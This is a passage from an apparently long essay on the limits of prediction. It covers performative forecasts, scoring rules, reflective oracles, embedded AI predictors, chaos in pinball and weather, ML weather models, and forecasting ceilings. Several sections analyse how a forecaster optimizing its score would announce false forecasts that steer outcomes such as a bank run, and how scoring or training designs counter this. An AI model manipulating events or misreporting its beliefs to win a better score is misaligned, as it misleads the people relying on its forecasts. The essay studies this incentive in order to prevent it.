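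Each of the sequences that defeated computable predictors was fixed in advance and defeated one particular predictor. The box reacts to the number typed into it, so it defeats anyone who has to enter one, even someone with unlimited computing power. Read literally, the definition of superprediction can't be satisfied in a world where the AI has to announce its forecasts to such a box. The onlooker's score shows that the loss can be avoided, though not by whoever has to announce the forecast.

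### The predictor and the avoider

In 1965 Michael Scriven used a similar idea to argue that human behavior is essentially unpredictable, even if physics is deterministic. He imagined an avoider, a person who wants above all not to be predicted. The avoider knows as much as the predictor and calculates as reliably, so he works out the forecast without being told it and does something else.

Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that this argument tacitly assumes that both the predictor and the avoider can finish their calculations. They see no reason to think that both can, since each has to work through the other's calculation, and the time each needs therefore depends on how long the other calculates. If each needs more steps than the other uses, whoever has more steps available wins, as in a game of naming the larger number.

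For any given avoider, some predictor has enough time to predict him, and for any given predictor, some avoider has enough time to escape her. This doesn't mean that one avoider could escape every predictor, just as no single sequence defeated every computable predictor. Even unlimited time wouldn't guarantee that he could, because the predictor could have unlimited time too, and then neither might ever finish.

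This reply works only if the avoider has to calculate the forecast for himself. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, remove the race by making the predictor write down a prediction $P$, either 0 or 1, at a fixed time before the action $A$, and then showing it to the avoider. A correct prediction requires $P = A$, but the avoider makes sure that $A = \text{not-}P$. The predictor therefore has to solve

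$$P = \text{not-}P,$$

which has no solution, however fast she calculates.

An observer outside the universe could predict the avoider's choice, because the avoider can't react to a prediction made outside the universe. Even the predictor can know what will happen. Suppose she always writes 0 when she finds no consistent answer. Then everyone, including her, can work out that she will write 0 and the avoider will choose 1. But she can't correct her prediction by writing 1, because he would then choose 0. An AI judged on its private probabilities could therefore pass a test that it would fail if judged on its announcements.

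The box might still seem to conflict with determinism, because complete knowledge of the present should be enough to predict which light will flash. Ismael replies that nothing inside the universe can have such knowledge. In special relativity, what happens here in an hour can depend on events up to a light-hour away whose signals haven't reached us yet. This is correct, but it doesn't explain why the forecaster fails. She needs to know very little about the universe to predict a tabletop device, and she does it easily when somebody else types in the number. The other half of Ismael's account explains her failure better, which is that the evidence is connected to the flash only through her own announcement.

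In many domains this interference is negligible. Rummens and Cuypers note that the gravitational pull of the equipment used to calculate Jupiter's orbit has no practical effect on the orbit. Ismael's examples of strong interference come from social life, where published election forecasts influence who votes and investors trade on each other's predictions.

### Forecasts that agree with their own effects

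Most people react less perversely than the box. Suppose a supermarket chain announces a probability $p$ that its flour will run out this week, and some customers respond by stocking up. Let the actual chance of a shortage be

$$f(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p.$$

If the chain announces 0%, the chance is 10%. If it announces 50%, the chance is 40%. A forecast is self-consistent if it is correct after people react to it, which means $f(p) = p$. Here that gives $0.4p = 0.1$, so the only self-consistent forecast is 25%.

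In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a self-consistent forecast exists whenever the reaction to the forecast is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps. For a yes/no question, the actual chance can't be lower than an announcement of 0 or higher than an announcement of 1. Since the chance changes continuously with the announcement, the two must be equal for some announcement from 0 to 1. For questions with more than two possible answers, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

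This result doesn't apply to the box because its chance of flashing green jumps from 1 to 0 at 0.5. If the box read the number through a slightly noisy sensor, that chance would fall steeply but smoothly, and an announcement of 0.5 could be correct. The logical market described earlier prevents self-defeating prices in the same way, by requiring traders to change their orders gradually.

A self-consistent forecast need not be the only one. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. They take the chance of a run to be

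$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9),$$

which has three self-consistent forecasts: 10%, 60% and 90%. The evidence about the bank is the same in each case, and each forecast would be correct if the newspaper printed it. "Maximally accurate" no longer picks out one answer, and whoever chooses among the three helps decide whether the bank survives.

In the extreme case, any forecast the forecaster makes will come true. Ismael imagines asking an oracle what answer it is about to display. Whatever answer it displays will be true, so the question provides no basis for choosing one answer over another.

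### A false forecast can have the best score

Earlier, the expected Brier score split into an avoidable part and the entropy. The same algebra still applies, but the chance now depends on the announcement:

$$\text{expected score} = \underbrace{(p - f(p))^2}_{\text{avoidable}} + \underbrace{f(p)\,(1 - f(p))}_{\text{entropy}}.$$

Honest forecasts scored best when the forecaster had no influence over the second term. Now that her forecast affects the event, she can reduce that term by making the event easier to predict. In the flour example, the two terms add up to $0.1 + 0.4p - 0.2p^2$, which rises all the way from $p = 0$ to $p = 1$.

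| Announcement | Actual chance | Avoidable | Entropy | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The best-scoring announcement is 0. It is false, because the chance of a shortage is 10%, but it calms customers and halves the entropy. The honest forecaster scores almost twice as badly. Customers are better off with the false forecast in this example, but that is a coincidence. In the bank example, the best-scoring announcement is that a run is certain. It raises the actual chance of a run to 94.6% and gives an expected score of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the honest forecast of 10%.

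Weaker influence leads to smaller lies. If the best announcement lies strictly between 0 and 1, setting the derivative of the expected score to zero gives

$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\,\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big).$$

The error is the strength of the influence, $f'(p)$, times the announced forecast's distance from 50%. Suppose the chance of a flour shortage were $0.2 + 0.2p$. The honest forecast would still be 25%, but the best-scoring one would be about 17%, which would make the actual chance about 23%.

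Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve the problem in general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there is a reaction whose only self-consistent forecast isn't the best-scoring one. If the reaction is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best-scoring forecast has zero probability of being self-consistent, unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0. In their simulations of 948 random reactions with five possible outcomes, using a rule equivalent to the Brier score, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the actual probabilities was 0.10.

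For yes/no questions, special scoring rules can make the error as small as one likes if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. But these rules weight some errors far more heavily than others. Suppose the actual chance can move as much as the forecast does, and the rule must keep the error to about one percentage point. Under the formula Oesterheld and colleagues give for their own rule, scores near two thirds are then about 130,000 times larger than scores near one half. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this kind of imbalance. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also constructs rules that discourage manipulation, in a model of yes/no forecasts that includes audits.

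### Stable and optimal predictions

Machine-learning researchers call this subject *performative prediction*, a name from a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. A prediction is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest expected loss when its effect on the outcome is taken into account. It is *performatively stable* if no other prediction would have a lower expected loss on the outcomes it causes. In the flour example, the optimal prediction is 0 and the stable one is 0.25. Oesterheld and colleagues show that with a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable predictions are exactly the self-consistent ones.

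Repeated retraining can find a stable prediction without anyone knowing $f$. If the supermarket announces 0, flour runs out in 10% of weeks. If it retrains on those records and announces 10%, flour runs out in 16% of weeks. Announcing 16% then raises the rate to 19.6%. Each round removes 40% of the remaining distance to the stable prediction of 25%.

In the bank example, the newspaper's forecasts drift toward 10% if the first one is below 60%, and toward 90% if it is above 60%. Retraining leads to one of these futures without optimizing for which one. Oesterheld and colleagues think this could be safer than an AI that picks the future with the best score.

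The way a system learns therefore matters as much as the rule that scores it. Fitting a system to past records treats outcomes as unaffected by its predictions, which leads toward stable predictions, whereas a system that tries out announcements and repeats those that score well would learn to announce 0 for flour. Prediction markets can also produce nearly self-consistent forecasts if no trader has much influence on the price.

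A superpredictor could be defined as having either the lowest possible expected loss or no avoidable loss. Under the first definition, it will manipulate outcomes whenever that improves its score. Under the second, it must be self-consistent. The second definition is closer to what people want from a forecast, although it allows three answers about the bank and none about the box.

### Hiding the forecast

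The simplest fix is to keep forecasts secret until the outcome is known. The outcome can't react to a forecast that nobody sees, so the predictor again does best by reporting what it believes. But a secret forecast is useless for decisions, and acting on it can reveal it. If the supermarket privately expects a shortage and triples its flour order, the forecast affects the outcome even though no customer has read it. Secrecy also fails against Scriven's avoider, who works out the forecast for himself.

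Alternatively, developers can ask the AI what would happen if nobody read its forecast. To score its answers, they can hide a random 1% of forecasts and count only those. The AI then gains nothing from influencing readers, because nobody reads the forecasts that determine its score.

However, the published answers estimate what would happen if no forecast were published. Suppose the chance of a flour shortage is 15% in weeks without a forecast. The AI correctly answers 15%, the supermarket publishes the number, and the chance rises to 19%. Readers could correct for this if they knew $f$, but then they would have to do part of the forecasting themselves. Scoring is also slow, since it takes about 10,000 forecasts to collect 100 hidden ones.

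### Forecasting the result of each response

A more useful solution is to make a separate forecast for each way people might respond. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with a simplified epidemic. The government imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above 0.5, and there are many infections if and only if it doesn't. As in the box example, no single probability is correct. But the forecaster can correctly predict many infections without distancing and few with it. The government then chooses distancing, and both forecasts remain correct.

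This works if the forecast affects infections only through the government's decision. If frightened people also stay at home voluntarily, the forecast for "no distancing" changes the infections it describes, so it would have to be conditional on people's private behavior too. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if one knows only which things influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if the stated conditions block every path from the forecast to the outcome. For a bank run, that might mean a separate forecast for every pattern of withdrawals, which would help depositors little in deciding whether to withdraw.

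Even when correct conditional forecasts exist, ordinary scoring can reward false ones. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm, restated here in medical terms. One treatment works half the time and another works a quarter of the time, and the doctor gives whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster honestly reports 50% and 25%, the doctor chooses the first treatment and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% and 25%, the doctor chooses the second and the expected score improves to 0.1875. Nobody then receives the first treatment, so the false 20% forecast is never checked.

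The doctor could instead choose at random, giving each treatment some chance, and divide the predictor's score for the chosen treatment by the probability of choosing it. If a treatment is given to one patient in a hundred, its score is then multiplied by a hundred each time it is given, so the predictor gains nothing by steering the doctor away from it. But this method requires giving some patients the worse treatment.

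Another option is to reward the forecaster when the chosen treatment succeeds. She then wants the doctor to choose the better one, but she could still say 90% and 10% instead of 50% and 25%. Adding a small reward for accuracy about the chosen treatment corrects this, as long as it is too small to make her prefer the worse treatment. Even then, only the forecast for the chosen treatment is sure to be accurate.

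A third method estimates the avoidable part of the loss and scores only that. If $n$ separate events follow the same forecast $p$ and a share $\hat{p}$ of them happen, Boeken and colleagues use

$$(\hat{p} - p)^2 - \frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n-1},$$

which on average equals the avoidable loss exactly. Suppose the supermarket announces 0 to the customers of 20 similar shops, and three shops run out. The estimate is $0.0225 - 0.0067 = 0.0158$. On average it would be 0.01, while the honest announcement of 25% would average 0. Making shortages rarer no longer helps a dishonest forecaster. But the method needs at least two comparable outcomes from the same forecast, so it can't score a prediction about a single election.

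### Predicting oneself

A predictor's own outputs are events in the world, so "every domain" presumably includes them. Knowing one's own future actions isn't contradictory. Kurt Gödel thought that a complete theory of human behavior could exist, but that no mischievous person would ever learn it. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* (Calude, Campbell and colleagues, 1995) quotes his explanation, from notes by Rudy Rucker, that people who know themselves completely don't deliberately do the opposite of what they want. Someone who wants coffee can correctly predict that she will drink it, and the prediction gives her no reason to change her mind.

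A predictor also can't always forecast its own answers ahead of time. Calude and colleagues argue this by contradiction. Suppose a universal computer could always find the result of a calculation in less time than the calculation takes. It could then do this even for the fastest program that produces a given result on that computer. But to get the result sooner, it would need a faster program, and none exists.

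### Two predictors in one world

In *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008), David Wolpert proved that two predictors can't both be able to predict each other without error. Suppose two devices, A and B, answer yes/no questions, and any setting of one is possible with any setting of the other. To predict each other, each must be able to answer both "Will the other say yes?" and "Will the other say no?" correctly. But if A is asked whether B will say yes, and B is asked whether A will say no, they can't both be correct, because A's answer would have to match B's while B's answer would have to differ from A's.

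This proof uses no physics, so it holds however much the devices know and however quickly they work. It still allows one device to predict the other. It also applies only to definite answers. If the devices may give probabilities, the contradiction disappears, because each can answer at random and correctly assign the other a 50% chance of saying yes.

*Reflective oracles*, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described in 2015, generalize this solution. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that programs can query about any program, including programs that use the oracle. For example, a query might be whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability above 0.5. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above 0.5 and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly 0.5.

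A program could ask an oracle whether its own output is more likely to be 1 than 0, then do the opposite, outputting 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle always said yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always saying no would fail in the same way. But if the oracle says yes at random half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case. Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to show that the oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

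No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle. If one were, another program could calculate its probability of returning yes, instead of querying it, and output 0 if that probability was at least 0.5 and 1 otherwise. That would bring back the sudden jump that made the box unpredictable. The consistent answers exist only because programs receive the oracle's random answers and have no access to the probabilities behind them.

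### A predictor that includes itself

Solomonoff's mixture has trouble predicting worlds that contain other agents using it. Its hypotheses are programs, but no program can carry out Solomonoff induction, so an agent that relies on it may behave in ways that no hypothesis in the mixture describes. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues try to build an ideal predictor without this gap. Their work extends AIXI, the theoretical agent that plans with a prior like Solomonoff's.

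AIXI's hypotheses describe the agent's environment and treat the agent's actions as choices made from outside it. In the new theory, each hypothesis describes a whole universe that contains the agent. The agent predicts its own next action as well as its next observation, reweights the hypotheses by how well they predicted both, and then plans with these predictions.

The central assumption is that the agent's prior has a *grain of truth*, meaning it gives positive weight to the actual universe. If it does, a classical theorem implies that the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, even if the other agents keep learning and changing. The earlier bound on a mixture's total log loss also applies.

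The assumption is difficult to satisfy because the actual universe may contain other agents of the same kind. Each agent's prior must then give weight to universes whose inhabitants use the same prior. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a suitable predictor, the *Reflective Universal Inductor*, exists. It covers all computable universes and can also reason consistently about universes where agents use the inductor themselves, which resolves the regress of "I predict that you predict that I predict." They offer it as an alternative to reflective oracles.

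Predicting oneself can help predict others. Suppose two copies of one AI play a prisoner's dilemma. Each receives 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 5 and the other receives 0. If a copy treats the other's choice as independent of its own, defecting is always better. But if its model of the world implies a 90% chance that the other will make the same choice, it expects 2.7 points from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses leads naturally to such beliefs, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

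They also prove that agents with a grain of truth come close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, where each agent's behavior is nearly the best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions are related to everyone else's. The predictions converge whether or not agents should reason this way when choosing how to act. Critics would object that choosing to cooperate doesn't cause the copy to cooperate.

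The theory proves that an ideal predictor exists but doesn't give a practical way to build one. Since the inductor eventually learns every computable universe, Putnam's proof implies that no program can compute it. Convergence is also guaranteed only for what the agents do and see. Like AIXI with a bad prior, an agent that wrongly believes cooperating would provoke its neighbor may never try it, and so never learn otherwise. It could predict what will happen almost perfectly and still be wrong forever about what would happen if it cooperated.

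## How much of the world is predictable at all?

Many events don't react to forecasts, but some of them may still be impossible to predict. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the exact state of everything in the universe at one instant, and could analyze it all. For this intelligence, later called Laplace's demon, "nothing would be uncertain". In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) think that a similar picture encourages people to expect practically unbounded power from a superintelligence. They argue that physics would keep even an AI with unlimited computing power from predicting many things that matter.

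Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for some events, even to someone who knows the complete quantum state. A radioactive atom has a 50% chance of decaying within its half-life, and no measurement distinguishes the atoms that will decay from those that won't. Even a superpredictor would therefore have an expected log loss of 1 bit per atom. Some interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic. In David Bohm's, the exact positions of particles determine every outcome, but the theory also implies that nobody can learn those positions well enough to improve on the usual probabilities.

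Quantum randomness mostly averages out in large objects. The demon's other requirement, an exact measurement of the present, is a bigger problem because every instrument has limited precision. Measurement errors do little harm if they stay small, as they do when astronomers predict Jupiter's position next year, but in a chaotic system they grow exponentially.

### Twelve bounces

Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day, so that after $t$ days it is $2^t$ times its original size. If forecasts now work for ten days, extending them to twenty days requires measurements about a thousand times more precise, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Extending them to thirty days requires measurements about a million times more precise.

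Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates how fast errors grow in a simplified pinball machine. Three round disks, each with a radius $R$ of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with gaps $L$ of 5 cm between them. The table is flat and frictionless, and the ball bounces off the disks without losing speed. If the ball's path is off to one side by a tiny distance $d$, the ball hits a part of the disk that faces a slightly different direction, by an angle of at least $d/R$. Reflection doubles that angle, and by the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, its path is off by at least

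$$\frac{2L}{R}\,d = 5d.$$

An error the width of an atom, about $10^{-10}$ meters, grows by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, over twelve bounces. The error is then 2.4 cm, larger than a disk's radius, so a ball that should hit the middle of a disk might miss it completely. Heninger concludes that no intelligence, however great, could predict the ball's path for more than twelve bounces. With a launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimeter, about three bounces would be predictable, so a millionfold improvement in precision adds only eight or nine more.

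The number twelve depends on treating an atom's width as the best possible precision. Heninger appeals to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, but that principle limits the product of the uncertainties in position and momentum, and a heavy ball can have a very precise position without much uncertainty in its speed. For an 80-gram ball moving at one meter per second, the principle allows the error at the first disk to be as small as about $10^{-17}$ meters. That error would take about 22 bounces to grow to the size of a disk. Heninger's limit is too low, but making the starting position ten million times more precise adds only about ten bounces. In practice, air molecules and vibrations would ruin the forecast much sooner.

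### Averages and steering

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that the number of bounces doesn't affect how well anyone can play. The argument would be the same with 120 or 1,200 bounces instead of twelve. Heninger concedes that some people are much better at pinball than others. Professionals keep the ball away from the disks by catching it with the flippers and aiming it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers.

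Each catch stops the errors from building up, so a player who can correct the ball's path after every bounce needs to predict only one bounce at a time. These corrections also make the outcome easier for onlookers to predict. They can be confident that a champion will beat a novice without being able to predict where either player's ball will be in ten seconds. Much of the world is predictable for the same reason. For example, a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees however the air in it moves.

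Averages can stay predictable too. We can easily predict that July in Chicago will be warmer than January, even though nobody can forecast the temperature there on a particular day next July. Heninger and Johnson agree that one can reliably predict the statistics of the motion in relatively simple chaotic systems. They add that this can fail in more complicated ones, because the statistics may change unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

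Chaos therefore doesn't make superprediction impossible. A superpredictor would forecast the first few bounces with near certainty and later ones with less, and by the fiftieth it would only give how often the ball ends up in each place. It would still meet the definition, because no predictor could avoid the remaining loss. But on many of the questions people most want answered, it might be hardly better than a table of historical averages.

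### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

In the pinball machine, a better measurement always lets you predict a little further ahead. *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (Lorenz, 1969) proposed that some fluids are harder to predict. Even an extremely small error would ruin the forecast after a fixed time, so no observation could distinguish these fluids from systems that involve chance, although their equations are deterministic.

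The argument relies on two assumptions, which *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* states clearly. Errors in small features, such as gusts, spread to larger ones, such as storms, and errors double faster in smaller features. Suppose it takes 5 days for an error to spread to the largest weather systems from systems half their size. In a standard theory of turbulence, each halving of the size shortens this time by a factor of $2^{-2/3}$, or about 0.63. An error that starts in infinitely small features then reaches the largest ones after

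$$5\,(1 + 0.63 + 0.63^2 + \dots) \approx 13.5 \text{ days}.$$

Observing features half as large delays the error by one more term of this series. The first terms are days long, but the tenth is less than two hours. Even the finest possible network of instruments could not extend the forecast beyond 13.5 days.

Meteorologists widely accept Lorenz's conclusion that there is a finite limit to how far ahead weather can be predicted, but they have doubts about his model. The main objection is that it combines equations for a two-dimensional fluid with a distribution of energy that doesn't fit them. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues point out that known mathematical results about two-dimensional flow are hard to reconcile with a finite limit. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that errors in the largest features may often limit regional forecasts, so errors in small features may not be the only cause.

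Estimates of how far ahead weather can be predicted differ widely. The best forecasts of large-scale weather are currently useful for nine or ten days. Craig and Selz put the limit for pressure, temperature and wind in the middle latitudes about a week beyond current forecasts. Scientists at the University of Miami and a partner institute put it at around 129 days, according to Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?*.

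### Thirty days, in hindsight

Machine-learning models are a new way to test the limit. They learn to predict weather from about 40 years of past data, and they run so fast that researchers can repeat a forecast thousands of times with small changes. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used such repeated forecasts to test whether a better description of today's weather could extend forecasts far beyond two weeks.

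The researchers ran GraphCast, a leading weather model, from 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. For each one, they compared the forecast with the weather that followed, calculated how to change the starting data to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The changes were about as large as the usual uncertainty in such data. With starting data fitted to 14 days of weather, the average squared error on day 10 fell by 86%, and the smallest improvement in any case was 77%. They then fitted 61 cases to 32 days of weather. These forecasts were as accurate on day 15 as ordinary ones are on day 5, and they met a common standard for useful skill until day 27.5. A statistically significant advantage remained until day 33.

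The fitting used the weather that GraphCast was supposed to predict, so none of these were ordinary forecasts. Day 27.5 is inside the fitted period, and day 33 is one day after it. The 14-day fits kept some advantage until about day 30, but an ordinary forecast starting on day 14 would also have had skill for part of that time. Vonich and Hakim say the result proves that such starting data exist, but that nobody yet knows how to find them in advance.

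They also thought the fitting might have compensated for GraphCast's own faults, as well as making the starting data more accurate. When they gave the altered data to a different model, Pangu-Weather, that model's error on day 4 fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, studied this problem further using 36 starting dates in 2017. This time they also fitted GraphCast itself to each stretch of weather while leaving the starting data unchanged. Over ten days, this reduced the error by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from fitting the starting data. Even a correction to GraphCast with only 1,536 adjustable numbers reduced the error on day ten by 71%. If changing the model helps nearly as much as changing the data, the improvement from changing the data is weak evidence that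 the original data were at fault.

In another test, Vonich and Hakim accepted a change to the starting data only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. The new data reduced GraphCast's error by 31% and Pangu-Weather's by 21%. That is probably a better estimate of how much the starting data really improved, though the two models may share some faults. They now say they are less sure that their 30-day result shows a longer limit on predictability.

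These models may also be unsuitable for testing Lorenz's argument. In *Can AI‐based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) found that none of the AI weather models they tested realistically reproduced the rapid growth of very small errors. Some showed no sign of a fundamental limit, and others showed one only because of numerical noise. A model that lacks the mechanism Lorenz described can't show how much that mechanism limits forecasts of the real atmosphere.

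In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the missing mechanism to the training data, which leave out small and fast features. The models learn the average effect of these features on larger ones but don't reproduce their fast-growing errors. Pangu-Weather comes in four versions, which predict 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours ahead and reach later times by repeating the step. With shorter steps, the growth of small errors came closer to what Lorenz expected, but useful forecasts shrank from 9.3 days to 2.0. Part of this decline may occur because the one-hour version has to reuse its own output 24 times as often as the 24-hour version. In a simplified mathematical system, where Hassanzadeh and colleagues could control the training data exactly, models trained on complete data also forecast the large features much worse than models trained on coarse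 data.

So leaving out detail can improve a real forecaster's predictions, even though extra evidence can never hurt an ideal forecaster. We still don't know how far ahead the weather can be predicted. Actual forecasts show that the limit is at least nine or ten days for large-scale patterns, and the experiments with hindsight don't reliably raise that minimum.

### Predicting how children's lives turn out

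People's lives have no known equations, so researchers have estimated their predictability by holding a contest. Salganik and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The Fragile Families study had followed several thousand American children from birth, with repeated interviews and tests. The organizers gave researchers the data on 4,242 families up to the child's ninth year, almost 13,000 variables for each family, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15:

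- the child's school grades
- the child's perseverance, or "grit"
- whether the family had been evicted
- how much material hardship the family faced
- whether the main caregiver had lost a job
- whether the main caregiver had taken part in job training

The teams could see these outcomes for half the families. The organizers scored the final predictions on other families, whose outcomes they had kept secret, using

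$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{total squared error of the predictions}}{\text{total squared error of always guessing the average}}.$$

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone. Of the 160 teams that made valid submissions, the best scored about 0.2 on hardship and grades and about 0.05 on the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average. The winners, many of whom used complex machine learning, did only slightly better than a simple statistical model with four variables. Three described the mother (her race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth), and the fourth was an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

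The teams also tended to make their largest errors on the same families, whichever method they used. To find out why, Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed members of 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They divide the error into two parts. One part would remain even if the data were used in the best possible way, because important events happened after the data ended, or because the survey missed or badly measured something. The other part is *learning error*, which arises because there are too few families to learn the best way of using the data.

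Only events after age nine come close to being unpredictable in principle, and even some of those might have had detectable causes. A better questionnaire would reduce the errors from missing or inaccurate answers. Learning error was probably large, because there were about 2,100 families to learn from and six times as many variables, and more families would reduce it. The contest shows how little anyone could predict from this survey with the methods of the time, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to use similar data to decide which families need help. But we can't tell from it how much a superpredictor could learn from the same 13,000 variables, let alone from richer ones.

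### What a plateau can prove

When 160 teams all stop at about the same score, it is tempting to blame chance for the remaining error. But a plateau among known methods shows only how much is predictable *at least*, never how much is predictable *at most*. Let $S$ be the best expected Brier score that any known method achieves, and $S^*$ the best that any method could achieve with the same evidence. Then

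$$S^* \le S,$$

and $S$ puts no limit on how far below it $S^*$ may be. A hundred more teams with the same score wouldn't change this, especially if they all learned the same methods from the same textbooks.

Weather forecasting has seen a large mistake of this kind. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, one estimate held that forecasting from past weather alone would take about $10^{30}$ years of records. AI models do it with about 40 years. The estimate was based on a method in which a forecaster searches the records for a day that closely resembles today and sees what happened next. Neural networks use a different method, so that limit doesn't apply to them.

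Showing that little more is predictable takes a different kind of evidence. It can come from a theory of how the outcome comes about, like the theory of radioactive decay. Lorenz, in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, combined both kinds of evidence for the weather. He used the observed skill of forecasts to set a lower bound on predictability and the instability of the atmosphere to set an upper bound. To estimate the instability, he measured how much forecasts for the same day differed when they started from different days. The upper bound was only as reliable as the weather model that produced those forecasts.

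The other option needs no theory or forecasts, only a record of past cases. If two cases have identical evidence, a forecaster has no basis for treating them differently, so any difference between their outcomes causes unavoidable error. For yes/no questions, the lowest possible expected Brier score is half the probability that two such cases turn out differently. In the rainy town, two low-pressure days will differ, one wet and one dry, 32% of the time ($2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2$). Half of that is 0.16, the lowest score anyone can expect with only a barometer.

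This method needs many exact matches, and no two families give the same 13,000 answers. The more detailed the evidence, the harder it is to find out how much it could predict, so nobody has a good upper bound for most questions about people. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, is right that the existence of limits does not mean humans are close to them, though uncertainty about the limit is not a reason to expect large gains.

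### Football games and box offices

*Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves, Watts and Pennock, 2010) provides some of the best-known evidence for a low ceiling on predictability. It compares prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the prices serve as forecasts, with simple statistical models. One model predicted American football games using only home advantage and the two teams' win-loss records. Another predicted films' box-office receipts from the number of screens and Google search traffic. The markets' errors were only about 3% smaller for football and 6% smaller for films. Daniel Reeves has since cited this result to argue that top forecasters may already be near the limit.

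*Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander's reply from August 2026, disputes the comparison by considering an even simpler model, which ignores the teams and uses only home advantage. Alexander calculates that switching from the win-loss model to a market improves predictions half as much as switching from the home-advantage model to the win-loss model. If knowing which teams are playing is a big advantage, then the market's further improvement is not trivial.

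Alexander also argues that sport is a misleading example because leagues design it to be uncertain. They use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, since few people would watch a game with an obvious winner, but nobody designs wars or elections this way. The easiest question about a sports league might have a 90% favorite, whereas a forecaster could give well under a 1% chance that the United States will bomb Canada next month.

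Goel and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They repeated the comparison for games between a winning team and a losing one, which made up 37% of the data. The typical error of the model with only home advantage rose to 15.1 points, but the win-loss model's error was 13.5 and the two markets' errors were 13.0 and 13.2, so the markets' advantage over the win-loss model stayed small even when the teams were uneven. This is a good answer for football, but the result of an uneven football game is still much less certain than the answer to most questions about whether Canada will be bombed.

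Alexander's best evidence comes from Metaculus, a forecasting site with mostly geopolitical questions. Professional forecasters there had a Brier score 0.13 better than that of someone who always says 50%, while the markets in the sports data were 0.04 better. The forecasters removed about three times as much uncertainty as the sports result would suggest. This shows that geopolitical questions are more predictable than football games, perhaps because many of them are easy. But it too is only a lower bound on predictability, because it doesn't show how much the professionals are still missing.

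### Three guesses at the ceiling

Alexander nevertheless thinks there is about a 70% chance that AIs will become far better than top human forecasters. To estimate how much better, he uses the scale described earlier, on which the maximum is 100, professional superforecasters score about 35, and someone who always says 50% scores about −20. He then bases his estimates of AI's possible advantage on the size of three earlier advances, one of which involves Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally good forecasters.

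| Assumed size of AI's advantage over top humans | Maximum score | Average forecast for an event that happens, if the market says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The advantage of prediction markets over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| The advantage of Samotsvety over professional superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| The advantage of chess computers over human champions | 85 | 62% |

For the chess estimate, Alexander notes that computers can now give top humans a handicap of about 2.4 pawns. He rounds this up to three pawns, which he equates with three times the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals.

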